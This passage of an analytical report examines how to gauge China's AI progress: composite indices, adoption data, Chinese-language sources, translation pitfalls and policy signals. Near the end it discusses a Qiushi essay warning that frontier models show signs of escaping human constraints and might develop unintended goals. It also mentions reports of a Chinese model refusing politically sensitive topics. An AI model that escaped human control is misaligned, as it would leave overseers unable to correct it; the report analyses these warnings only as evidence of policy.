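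*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) scores the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4. It reports weighted points for each country. The table shows those points divided by the weights, so that every dimension runs from 0 to 100.

| Dimension | Weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 56.5 | 51.5 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 74.0 | 56.0 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 86.0 | 66.5 |
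| Education and talent | 15% | 60.2 | 58.1 |
| AI for science | 10% | 71.5 | 69.1 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 89.0 | 53.0 |
| Social impact | 10% | 41.0 | 70.0 |

Giving all seven dimensions equal weight changes little, with the United States leading by 68.3 to 60.6. But if the 10 percent weight for policy and governance goes to social impact instead, the United States leads by only 63.4 to 61.1. Moving another 5 percentage points of weight from technical performance to social impact puts China just ahead, by 61.3 to 61.1.

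Those weights would be easy to defend. Social impact covers the spread of AI in daily life, which many people would consider worth more than a tenth of the total. The policy score depends partly on how many policy documents a country has issued, and more documents may not mean better AI.

The two indices can't show a trend either, because their scores were calculated differently. Ding measured shares of a world total, and China scored about half as high as the United States in 2018. Li and Yin measured each country against fixed benchmarks, and China scored 87 percent as high in 2025.

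### The case for diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, as opposed to its invention. Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, argues that it matters more than invention for national power, and that analysts who judge China by its breakthroughs have been looking at the wrong evidence. The argument has five premises:

1. A country's power depends in the long run on productivity growth, which means getting more output from the same resources.
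2. A few general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, can raise productivity in almost every industry.
3. They do so only after businesses throughout the economy have adopted them and changed how they work, so wide adoption matters more than being first.
4. AI is a general-purpose technology.
5. China is much better at inventing new technologies than at spreading them.

If all five are true, China will gain less from AI than its models and papers suggest.

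The first premise limits the argument to economic competition. Ding told the senators that invention may deserve priority where prestige, control of supply chains or military power is at stake. For example, the first country to develop a powerful hacking model might gain an advantage long before small businesses had adopted AI.

Ding relies on history for the third premise. Between 1870 and 1914, the United States grew faster than Britain and Germany without dominating the most important inventions in electricity and chemicals. Ding attributes its advantage to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across almost every branch of American industry. But there have been few industrial revolutions to learn from, and the countries involved also differed in many other ways.

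The fourth premise is less controversial. A study of job advertisements found that machine learning was more likely to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

Most of the dispute concerns the fifth premise, China's "implementation gap". Ding reports that in 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. In 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized businesses had begun projects that used data to predict and improve their operations. Censorship, rules on storing data and a shortage of skilled staff made adoption harder. Chinese media reported in 2023 that many industrial companies weren't really using large models, which performed poorly on specialised tasks and were expensive to adapt.

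Ding also divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups, innovation and diffusion. China's average world ranking on the innovation indicators was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9. On the diffusion indicators, China averaged 47.2 and the United States 26.9. This is another composite measure, and the result depends on which indicators Ding put in each group.

Much of this evidence predates ChatGPT and concerns computing in general. A country that was slow to adopt cloud services may well be slow to adopt AI, but it could also catch up. Ding cites a 2019 report that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt industrial robots, among other technologies. By 2023, according to Li and Yin, China accounted for 51.1 percent of the robots installed worldwide. The claim about invention is also dated. Ding told the senators in 2023 that Chinese language models trailed by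 years, but by 2026 most estimates of the gap were in months. If China has almost caught up in building models, though, how well it uses them matters even more.

### How many people use AI

Chinese leaders seem to agree that diffusion matters. In August 2025 the State Council issued a directive on its AI Plus initiative, which calls for using AI in science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The directive sets a target of more than 70 percent penetration for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

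Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* partly supports Ding's doubts about this top-down approach. The government wants state-owned enterprises to lead the adoption of AI, but in a 2022 survey, only 4.5 percent of executives at these companies said their digital transformation was meeting expectations. Trivium expects AI to spread faster among consumers, because digital payments and platforms are already common.

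American data seem to confirm the gap. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. China isn't among the 25 leading economies in the report, so its share was probably no higher than that of Italy, which ranked 25th with 30.2 percent. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives earlier Microsoft estimates of 26.3 percent for the United States and 15.4 percent for China.

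Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*, which draws on the same data, describes the United States as the world leader in AI innovation but only 21st in adoption. This supports Ding's distinction between invention and diffusion, although here it is the United States that lags in diffusion.

Microsoft's estimates are least reliable for China. They start from activity on Windows computers, which *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for device access and mobile phone use. Where many people use AI mainly on their phones, the result depends heavily on that adjustment. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China and that the figures include only selected websites and apps.

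Microsoft also estimates that DeepSeek has 89 percent of the Chinese market, according to The Decoder. That figure is hard to believe because ByteDance's Doubao is also one of the most popular chatbots in China, and it suggests that Microsoft's data miss many Chinese users.

A survey by the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, put the number of generative AI users in China at 515 million in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. That is more than twice Microsoft's earlier estimate for China and higher than its estimate for the United States. These figures don't establish that China was ahead, because a fair comparison needs the same method in both countries, and a similar survey of Americans might also have found more users than Microsoft did.

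Both figures also count people who use AI only occasionally. Ding cites a 2024 survey in which only 7 percent of Americans used ChatGPT daily, and many people in the six countries surveyed had tried generative AI only once or twice.

A phone with a built-in AI assistant could count towards the 70 percent target in AI Plus even if its owner never used the assistant. Microsoft's estimates leave out AI features built into other software, so China could meet its target with hardly any change in Microsoft's figure. Neither measure would show whether factories and small businesses had become more productive, which is what Ding's argument is about.

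### What downloads leave out

People often cite download counts as evidence that Chinese open-weight models are popular, but these counts don't measure the number of users. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, or its automated systems can download the same model a thousand times. People who use a model through an app don't download the weights.

Stanford HAI's figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, cover the 200 most-downloaded models each week, which make up about half of all downloads. The figures classify models by the developer's country, so they can't show how many people in China use the models. A growing share comes from "unaffiliated" accounts with no country attached.

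Counts of software projects have similar gaps. In 2025, China had 11 percent of the AI projects starred by at least ten users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, while the United States had 32 percent. Many Chinese programmers instead use domestic sites such as Gitee and GitCode, for which Stanford HAI has no data. It also stopped locating Chinese GitHub users by their internet addresses because so many hide them with virtual private networks (VPNs). It now relies on the location in each user's profile, so China's share depends partly on how many programmers fill it in.

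## What Chinese-language sources add, and where they mislead

Databases built outside China mostly cover what Chinese organisations publish in English or on foreign websites. Stanford HAI's figures, for example, leave out the code-sharing sites Gitee and GitCode. Many of the government notices, company accounts, news stories and complaints that would help an outside observer appear only in Chinese.

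### What each kind of source can show

Policy texts are evidence of what the leadership wants officials to do. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, the 2025 directive behind AI Plus, stresses the value of a thriving open-source ecosystem. The directive shows that the central government favours openness too, which someone who read only the companies' announcements might miss, taking the publication of model weights for a purely commercial tactic. It does not show that officials told any company to publish its weights.

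Company filings are more reliable than press releases because a company can face penalties for false accounts. Z.ai has had to publish its finances since it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so outsiders can compare its market value with its small revenue. Companies listed in Hong Kong also report in English, but those listed in Shanghai, including several chip designers, report mainly in Chinese.

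Developers describe how they built a model in a technical report. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026) examines the reports of five Chinese developers for details of their training data. InternLM's developers reported that Chinese and English web pages made up 86.46 percent of their training data. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion tokens but disclosed almost nothing about their sources. The leading laboratories write these reports in English, so a reader who doesn't know Chinese misses little.

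The Chinese trade press has contacts among suppliers, customers and staff. Chinese journalists reported the idle computing capacity and "fake" clusters before ChinaTalk described them in English. A national total of computing power would not have revealed either, because it includes unused chips.

Engineers sometimes post information their employers would rather keep private. In July 2025 an anonymous author who claimed to have worked on Huawei's Pangu models published a long account in Chinese, alleging that colleagues had passed off adapted versions of competitors' models as their own. Huawei's laboratory denied copying. Outsiders can't verify the author's identity, but they can use a post like this to decide what to look for in the models.

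Court, corporate and procurement records can show who bought or owned something. C4ADS used such records to trace buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Court rulings also show how rules work in practice. For example, some Chinese copyright decisions have favoured AI businesses, which you wouldn't guess from the regulations alone.

### Three translation projects

Most English-speaking analysts depend on other people to find and translate this material. Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, carries English summaries of selected Chinese articles, often from the trade press or research institutes, with links to fuller translations. It has also published comparisons of successive drafts of documents, including a security standard for generative AI.

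DigiChina, a Stanford University project, focuses on law and policy. Four specialists produced its full translation of the State Council's 2017 plan. After the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held a session on AI in April 2025, DigiChina's *Forum* published interpretations from several specialists. One, Paul Triolo, explained that experts use these sessions to brief senior leaders, while Xi Jinping uses them to send signals to an industry. A reader who had only the translated text might have mistaken the session for a decision-making meeting.

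CSET translates official documents, including *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), an account of the session by Xinhua, the state news agency. Xinhua issued it on 26 April, and CSET dated its translation 28 April. CSET names the translator, Ben Murphy, adds footnotes, and links to an archived copy of the original, which readers can still check if the Chinese page disappears.

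Readers of all three see only what the translators chose to translate. Translations also go out of date. CSET's translation of the generative AI standard is based on an early draft that differs from the version China adopted.

### Two words with two meanings

The term 通用人工智能 combines 人工智能, "artificial intelligence", with 通用, which can mean "general" or "general-purpose". GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations: artificial general intelligence (AGI), general artificial intelligence and general-purpose artificial intelligence. In one document, CSET chose "general purpose AI" and added a footnote about the alternative. The choice matters because a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot that can write both poems and code, can fall far short of AGI.

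In 2023 the Politburo used the term in a statement. Jiang and Feng, in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, told English readers that the statement called for attention to "the development of AGI". According to GovAI, the state-run *Economic Daily* defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition describes more than a simple chatbot, but it does not include a comparison with humans.

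The argument returned in March 2026, when a post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, quoted half a sentence from the new five-year plan, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which means "explore development paths for" either AGI or general-purpose AI. A commenter replied that the term had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was the better translation. Someone replied that a five-year plan commits state resources in a way the 2017 document did not. That is a fair point, but it holds for either translation, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

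Specialists disagree about the 2017 plan too. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats the plan as an early sign of an AGI goal, citing a phrase it translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Grammatically, "general" could describe either the intelligence or the models. In CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, Hannas and Chang put the Chinese term for AGI first among the misconceptions they discuss. The term alone therefore can't establish whether China's leaders want AGI. Translators can at least print the Chinese next to the English, so that readers know the translation involved a choice.

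The word 安全 covers both safety, such as preventing accidents, and security, such as protecting against attackers or threats to the state. Official English versions have used both words. A Chinese standards committee called its 2024 document the "AI Safety Governance Framework", while the 2025 standard sets "basic security requirements" for generative AI services. Both documents have 安全 in their Chinese titles.

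By January 2025, 302 generative AI services had completed the government filing that goes with China's 安全 assessments. The rules Wang and colleagues describe include upholding socialist values and preventing discriminatory content. An English reader who sees 安全 translated as "safety" may instead imagine tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But a reader who always sees it translated as "security" may overlook Chinese work on accidents and on keeping AI under human control.

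### When the official English differs

Readers can avoid some translation problems by using the Chinese government's own English, but that creates others. For a study published in 2022, Mokry compared selected passages in 91 Chinese foreign-policy speeches and documents from 2013–2019 with their official translations. The passages concerned the government's view of the world, its goals and its means of reaching them. Mokry, in *What’s Lost in Translation?*, sorts the differences into three types:

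- Minor differences leave the meaning alone, as when "international situation" becomes "world".
- Differences in degree make the same point more strongly or more weakly.
- Substantive differences change the meaning.

More than half of the documents contained some difference, and almost half contained at least one difference of degree or substance. Mokry judged that 91 percent of the substantive differences and 68 percent of the differences in degree changed the intentions that China signalled. In 70 percent of the substantive cases, the Chinese version expressed more ambitions at odds with existing international rules. For example, the Chinese version of the report to the 2017 Party Congress describes the government's intention to accelerate the transformation of global governance, while in the English version China has only encouraged its evolution.

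Every Party Congress report contained differences, but most domestic speeches by the Party leader and the foreign ministers had none. The categories depend on judgement. Mokry classes the loss of "current" from "the current global governance system" as a substantive difference. The word might hint that the system could change, but another researcher could easily have called its loss minor. Since the study covers foreign policy, its percentages may not hold for AI plans.

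The English version of a Chinese statement can be at least as informative as the original. Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, argues that the foreign ministry's English may be closer to what its diplomats actually told foreign governments, because the Chinese text is also meant to impress readers at home. According to Pearls and Irritations' *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, the Chinese account of a January 2025 phone call said that foreign minister Wang Yi used a proverb with US Secretary of State Marco Rubio that can amount to a warning to behave or face the consequences. The official English was "I hope you will act accordingly", and Rubio denied having received any warning. Without a recording, outsiders can't tell which text was more accurate, but the difference between them shows that Beijing wanted to sound tougher at home than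 abroad.

### "Super Intelligence" as seen from Beijing

Chinese readers of American documents now face a similar problem. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), but the order kept the existing legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. That definition covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people.

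An analyst in Beijing who read the new American documents literally would see a request for SI research funding as a plan to build superhuman machines. If the analyst counted how often the term appeared, the sudden rise in late 2026 would look like the start of a national programme, although the research might not have changed.

Chinese state television translated the new US name for AI literally as 超级智能, which is also the ordinary Chinese word for superintelligence. Its report, *特朗普签署行政令 美官方将“人工智能”改称为“超级智能”* (Zhang 张, 2026), repeated the White House's explanation that the technology had outgrown its old name. *特朗普签行政令* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, went further, with a headline about the US government banning "AI" altogether. Its writer had consulted the order on the White House website and correctly said that the legal definition was unchanged for now and that superintelligence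 normally means something nobody has built yet. The article still called the new name a major strategic shift and not a simple word game.

The writer understood the original text but not how much such an order changes in practice. In December Giella reported that some federal agencies were still using "AI". An English reader who takes every 通用人工智能 to mean AGI risks the same kind of mistake. The cases differ because the American order states its definition and Chinese plans often don't. The order also tells Trump's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, so SI could come to mean something different from AI.

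### Is it still necessary to read Chinese?

Machine translation is good enough to weaken the case for learning Chinese. Mokry ran the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL and compared the results with the official English versions. Both tools revealed every difference in degree that Mokry had found. Google Translate revealed 94.7 percent of the substantive differences and DeepL 97.4 percent, which would fit a total of 38, with Google missing two and DeepL one. The one both missed was 大国 ("great power"), which the Chinese version of a 2019 policy paper used for China and the English version left out.

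Mokry's test is several years old, and the best language models of late 2026 are far more capable than the tools it tested. They can also explain an allusion or list both meanings of an ambiguous term, if the user thinks to ask. Small models can be useful to someone who wants to keep documents on a private computer. Wang and colleagues compared six Chinese and four Western open-weight models, all small enough to run on such a computer, on 21 language variants. The two groups had very similar strengths and weaknesses, except that the Chinese models were better in Mandarin.

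Those tests measured how well the models process and understand text, not how well they translate it. Some of the Chinese models couldn't even identify Kazakh or Uyghur, so they would be a poor choice for sources in China's minority languages. Wang and colleagues also cite users' reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused to discuss Taiwan, Tibet and Tiananmen Square. Anyone translating a politically sensitive text with a Chinese model should compare the result with another model's translation.

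Mokry already had the right documents and knew where the differences were. An analyst without the documents has to find them first, and the obvious search terms often miss them. For example, a literal translation of "AI data centre" is 人工智能数据中心, but many Chinese announcements use 智算中心, or "intelligent computing centre". This may be why Pilz and colleagues relied on Chinese-language analysts for the Chinese part of their search.

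Readers also need to recognise political formulas and allusions. The State Council's AI Plus directive is a set of "Opinions", the standard translation of 意见. Ministries and local governments treat these as instructions, though an English reader could take them for suggestions. In the essay *China's AI Strategy*, Di, a professor at Renmin University, compares the spread of free Chinese models to "encircling the cities from the countryside". The newsletter Sinification published a translation with a note explaining that this was Mao Zedong's civil-war strategy of building strength in the periphery before challenging the centre.

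Readers also have to judge how much a source matters. Di recommends selling Chinese AI abroad "even at a loss if necessary", and Sinification notes that Di has frequent exchanges with officials at several ministries. Those contacts make the essay worth reading, but it is still one professor's advice, and even a perfect translation could mislead a reader who mistook the essay for government policy.

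AI agents can now do some of this work, such as suggesting Chinese search terms, explaining a stock phrase or looking up who owns a newspaper. But a user who knows no Chinese will struggle to tell when an agent has searched badly or confidently explained the wrong idiom. A sensible compromise is to use agents to read widely and have a specialist check the few passages on which a conclusion depends.

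Specialists' translations need checking too. In 2024 Matt Pottinger, a former White House official who reads Mandarin, and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, quoted Xi as telling Vladimir Putin that "we are the ones driving these changes together". They took this as a sign that Xi saw himself as an architect of world turmoil. An article in Pearls and Irritations gives a milder version, in which Xi says that "this" is part of the changes and proposes working together to promote it. It is unclear what "this" referred to. The milder translation may also be wrong, but machine translation gives people who don't read Chinese a quick way to notice that an expert's version is open to dispute.

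### Censorship, hype and borrowed stories

Censors remove some of the most useful material, and fear of censorship keeps other useful material from being written. If Chinese newspapers report no failures in a military project, the project may have had none, or nobody may have dared to write about them. Complaints about a company are more likely to survive than criticism of a national leader, so Chinese sources probably reveal more about commercial problems than about disagreements within the leadership.

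Promotion distorts the record in the other direction. Technology outlets compete for readers and often depend on the goodwill of the companies they cover. Some print announcements of new models and computing centres from companies and local governments with little checking. An outside reader who wouldn't trust an American company's press release can easily forget to be as sceptical of a translated Chinese article based on a press release.

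Some Chinese articles are translations of American texts. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”*, published by the business website Huxiu (虎嗅网) on 2 September 2026, is an abridged translation of a report by the think tank CNAS. The journal Wenhua Zongheng prepared the translation, whose preface warns readers that the text reflects American speculation and does not represent objective facts.

Above the preface, however, are four bullet points, and the heading of the first states flatly that China's military AI capability is already close to the American frontier. The evidence is a set of coding scores. In the translation itself, CNAS calls Chinese systems good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning, but not mature enough for wide deployment. Someone who found and translated only the heading could cite a Chinese website as confirmation of an American warning without adding any new evidence.

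The translation is also inconsistent about how leading Chinese systems perform on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test. One passage gives them about 50 percent, while a later one says that they can handle about three quarters of the tasks. Only the English original would show whether CNAS or the translator made the mistake.

Readers can often tell that a story was taken from another source by its list of references, a note naming the original publication or the phrase 据外媒报道 ("according to foreign media reports"). The same check is useful for statistics, such as the 2.7 percent gap that Fudan University took from Stanford.

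### Documents that foreigners can no longer reach

Foreign researchers had trouble with access even before the pandemic. In 2018 Greitens and Truex surveyed 562 China scholars in the social sciences. Of those who used archives, 26 percent reported problems getting access. About 9 percent of all respondents said the authorities had "invited [them] to tea" in the previous ten years, a euphemism for questioning. Truex, in *Researching China in Hard Times*, doubts that these figures still apply. Chinese academic journals and basic government statistics had become harder to access by 2023, and the people who still gave interviews spoke less freely than a decade earlier.

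In March 2023 Voice of America reported that China was about to limit access to CNKI, the Chinese journal database. From 1 April, CNKI suspended many foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Dissertations are a particular loss for anyone studying AI, because students often describe their equipment and data in more detail than a short article allows.

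Corporate data became harder to obtain around the same time. In spring 2023, foreign clients of Wind, a Chinese financial data company, reported losing access to some company-registration records, which analysts use to trace owners and subsidiaries. In August, the national statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record high. It resumed in January 2024 with a new method that excluded students, so the new figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

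These restrictions also bias the records that remain. If officials close the most revealing records first, a researcher who carefully reads everything still available will get a more flattering picture than the full record would give. The number of documents a foreigner can find on a subject may also fall because access is restricted, even if Chinese researchers are doing the same work as before.

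### Who reads whom

People who work on China often say that Chinese analysts read far more American work than Americans read Chinese work. This is plausible, since Chinese students learn English at school and American think tanks put most of their reports online for free. Truex complains that many of the new "China experts" in the United States have no Mandarin training and have never been to China.

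The CNAS translation on Huxiu fits the claim. It was the forty-fifth instalment that year of a column on international affairs, so Wenhua Zongheng's readers get such material regularly. Di's essay also shows a close reading of the White House's 2025 AI plan, noting its 23 pages and more than 90 recommendations. But these are two cases, and Wenhua Zongheng's editors had an obvious reason to choose an American report about China, so their choice is weak evidence of how much Chinese analysts read on other subjects.

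Chinese writing also reaches American readers. CSET numbers its translations, and its version of the AI Plus directive is number 652. In patent filings, Americans cite Chinese work more than Chinese inventors cite American work, so the asymmetry may be real among policy analysts but weaker or reversed among inventors.

A fairer test would take a random sample of think-tank reports from each country and count the references to work from the other. The count would have to include translations, because an American who reads a Chinese plan in CSET's translation will probably cite an English document, and a Chinese analyst who learned about *Red Lines*, the CNAS report, from Huxiu may cite a Chinese one.

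## What plans, speeches and military tenders can show

Someone who finds and correctly translates a Chinese plan still has to decide what it is evidence of. A plan to give the navy an AI system doesn't show that the navy has one, because the project can stall, shrink or turn into something else at any of several steps along the way.

### From an aim to a working system

| Step | Typical evidence | Why the next step may not follow |
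|---|---|---|
| Aim | Speech, essay, statement of goals | Leaders have many aims and may never assign anyone to this one |
| Order | Directive naming agencies and deadlines | The agencies may get no money for it |
| Budget | Government accounts, announcements of funds | Officials may spend the money late or on something else |
| Purchase | Contract award | The supplier may deliver late, or deliver something that doesn't work |
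| Working system | Tests, exercises, use in service | |

Each step from an aim to a working system makes the next more likely, but the uncertainty accumulates. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of success, an aim would produce a working system only about one time in four. The 70% figure is illustrative, and the shortfall in China's government guidance funds suggests that it is too high for some steps.

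Reasoning backwards from a system to the decision behind it is safer in one respect, because somebody has usually paid for a system that is in service. But the national leadership may not have ordered it, since a company or a single military unit could have started the project. The lack of a published order also doesn't show that no programme exists, especially in military matters.

### Who carried out the 2017 plan

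The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 belongs mostly to the first two steps. It set goals for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to be worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The plan had no overall budget. Officials were to use existing funds and draw in money from companies and private investors.

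Zeng (2021) argues in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* that competition for resources among groups inside China drives its AI plans. In this account, the groups' motives are economic and have little to do with global ambitions. Foreign readers have often treated the 2017 plan as the strategy of a single actor, which Zeng considers a mistake. In an interview for Chatham House's *Can China become the AI superpower?*, Zeng called the plan primarily a way of mobilising these groups. More than 20 cities then wrote their own AI policies, offering tax cuts and support for new businesses.

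The Party secretary of Guangxi, a region in southern China, declared that Guangxi "cannot be absent" from AI, although *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) points out that the region hardly matters to the national industry. The declaration is good evidence of how Guangxi's leaders want to look in Beijing, but poor evidence that anyone in Beijing wants an AI industry in Guangxi. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked a conference whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric cars. He would have had little reason to ask if the provinces had simply been carrying out his orders.

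An analyst who writes "China wants X" on the basis of a plan, speech or tender makes the unitary-actor error, treating a country as one person with one set of goals. The error also inflates totals, because an analyst who adds up the provinces' AI plans will count duplicated projects, including some that the central government would rather stop. Companies seeking local subsidies also have a reason to describe ordinary software projects as AI.

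Zeng gives good reasons not to read Beijing's intentions into every local project, but it would take the argument too far to conclude that Beijing has none. Cheng (2025) finds that local governments rely on financial support to get AI companies to follow the central government's objectives. If that works, the leadership can get much of what it wants without giving orders. This loose control may even be deliberate. Ding (2023), in *China's Uncharacteristic Approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development*, contrasts AI with China's usual industrial policy, under which the state backs a few national champions and insists on self-sufficiency. In AI, the state has relied on more companies and more open-source software.

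Claims about what China wants from AI are better when they name the actor. For example, the State Council wants businesses to adopt AI, Guangxi's leaders want investment, and some laboratory founders want AGI. These claims can all be true at once, but each needs its own evidence.

### Five questions to ask of a text

1. Who wrote it? A ministry can act on its own words, while a professor can only hope that somebody else will.
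2. Who is it for? Officials write differently for subordinates, foreign diplomats and investors.
3. What is its rank? A decision by the Party's Central Committee binds ministries and provinces. A signed article in a Party newspaper binds nobody, though it may indicate what the leadership finds acceptable.
4. What has changed from earlier wording? Chinese policy documents repeat a great deal from their predecessors, so a new phrase, or the disappearance of an old one, usually tells you more than the rest of the page.
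5. Did money or rules follow? If a year has passed without a budget, a regulation or a named agency, the text probably expressed an aim and no more.

The fifth question is the most informative, but nobody can answer it on the day of publication, which is when most commentary appears.

### An essay on AI escaping human control

On 16 November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") by Qing Yuan (青原). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, it might develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival.

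*Qiushi* gave no affiliation for the author, "Qing Yuan". This may be a pen name, which Party publications often use for collective articles. Readers therefore can't tell whether the author advises leaders on AI or specialises in writing about Party themes.

*Qiushi* is mainly for Party officials and theorists, but much of the essay concerns diplomacy. Qing Yuan praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body founded in Shanghai in 2026 on China's initiative, and criticises "individual countries", obviously meaning the United States, for their export controls. The warning about runaway AI strengthens the case for international bodies, because no country can contain such a danger alone. This gives the author a second motive for including the warning, though it may still be sincere.

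The essay appeared in a high-ranking journal, but it is a signed article, not a Party decision. It draws authority from a speech Xi gave at the World AI Conference in July 2026, which Qing Yuan quotes at length. One of Xi's four points was to be more aware of risks and keep AI safe and controllable. Qing Yuan doesn't attribute the essay's most striking sentence, a warning about models escaping human constraints, to Xi, so it carries less authority than the passages quoted from him.

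The call for controllable AI had appeared in the 2017 plan, but the claim that models are already showing signs of escape goes further. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The underlying concern was probably not new, because two months earlier The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same risks.

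The warning was also deliberate. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website reprinted the first part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face"). The editors kept the warning word for word but left out the quotations from Xi, the criticism of export controls and all the proposals. Someone who found only the reprint would think the essay was about the dangers of AI, but more than half of the original is about diplomacy and remedies.

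No money or rules had followed by early December, but three weeks is too short to expect any. Qing Yuan's own proposals include shared tools for detecting risks, systems for early warning and emergency response, and keeping AI under human control at all times. None has a budget, a responsible agency or a deadline. Qing Yuan also suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, but does not include loss of control among them.

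The essay is decent evidence that the Party's editors consider loss of control a serious subject that people may discuss in public, which could make it easier for Chinese researchers and officials to raise it. But it is weak evidence that any Chinese laboratory will have to change what it does. That evidence would be much stronger if Xi repeated the warning in a speech, or if a regulator required developers to test their models for such behaviour.

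### Is China racing to AGI?

The *Qiushi* essay could be cited on either side of the dispute over whether China is racing to AGI. Leaders who fear an intelligence explosion presumably think one is possible, which might be a reason to race for it or a reason not to. The dispute matters beyond China studies because a Chinese race to AGI is a common argument against the United States slowing down.

The clearest evidence for a race comes from the people who run the labs. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told Chinese journalists in 2023 and 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was his company's main aim in AI. Founders have reasons to state ambitious goals, which attract researchers and capital. But their aims matter because, as The Asset notes, the leading Chinese AI companies are privately owned, with only limited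 state involvement.

Some public bodies have similar programmes. In 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. The city is home to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose dean, Song-Chun Zhu, also directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI. At the national level, the Jamestown Foundation (2025) points to the 2017 plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" and to a Politburo session on AI in 2018. The Politburo discussed AI again in 2023 and 2025, and the five-year plan of March 2026 uses the same ambiguous term as the Beijing measures. All this shows sustained attention to AI from the leadership, but it does not show a decision to build AGI first.

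The main evidence against a race to AGI is what the central government has ordered. The AI Plus directive sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI devices and agents, but none for models' general ability. This fits Chan's testimony that policymakers aren't aiming for AGI.

Many influential people in China also doubt that large language models deserve the attention they get. Fu quotes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, as saying that such models are still far from being real production tools. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people exaggerate isolated successes. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called it a huge waste to keep building new foundation models, the general models on which developers build applications. Baidu has its own foundation model, so Li had an interest in discouraging competitors. Fu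 also cites a survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which most experts took a negative view of developing large language models. The survey dates from March 2023, before the first Chinese AI chatbot came out.

Some critics of large language models still support AGI. One of the critics Fu quotes is Zhu, who runs the state-backed AGI programme. Zhu thinks the excitement over large models has pushed basic research aside, and wants to reach general intelligence by another route. An analyst who classifies this view as "elite scepticism" is counting a supporter of AGI as evidence against an AGI race. Chinese companies also kept releasing large models despite the criticism.

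Much of what observers cite fits both views. A better Chinese model, a new data centre or a speech praising AI is what you would expect from a country racing to AGI, and also from one trying to put AI into every factory. Other observations would separate the two:

- If the government gathered the best chips in one or two laboratories for training, and left hospitals and factories to wait, that would point to a race. Spreading scarce chips among many users points the other way.
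- An official document that defined its target by comparison with human abilities, and gave a ministry money and a deadline to reach it, would remove the ambiguity of the Chinese term.
- A government that expected the first AGI to decide the contest would probably stop its laboratories from giving away the weights of their best models. China's leading developers were still publishing theirs in 2026, with the support of the State Council's AI Plus directive for open source.

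On this evidence, the most likely account is that several laboratories are pursuing AGI while the central government mostly pushes adoption and keeps its options open. A secret state programme could also exist, but it would need many chips, and large chip purchases are hard to hide.

### What the PLA asks for and buys

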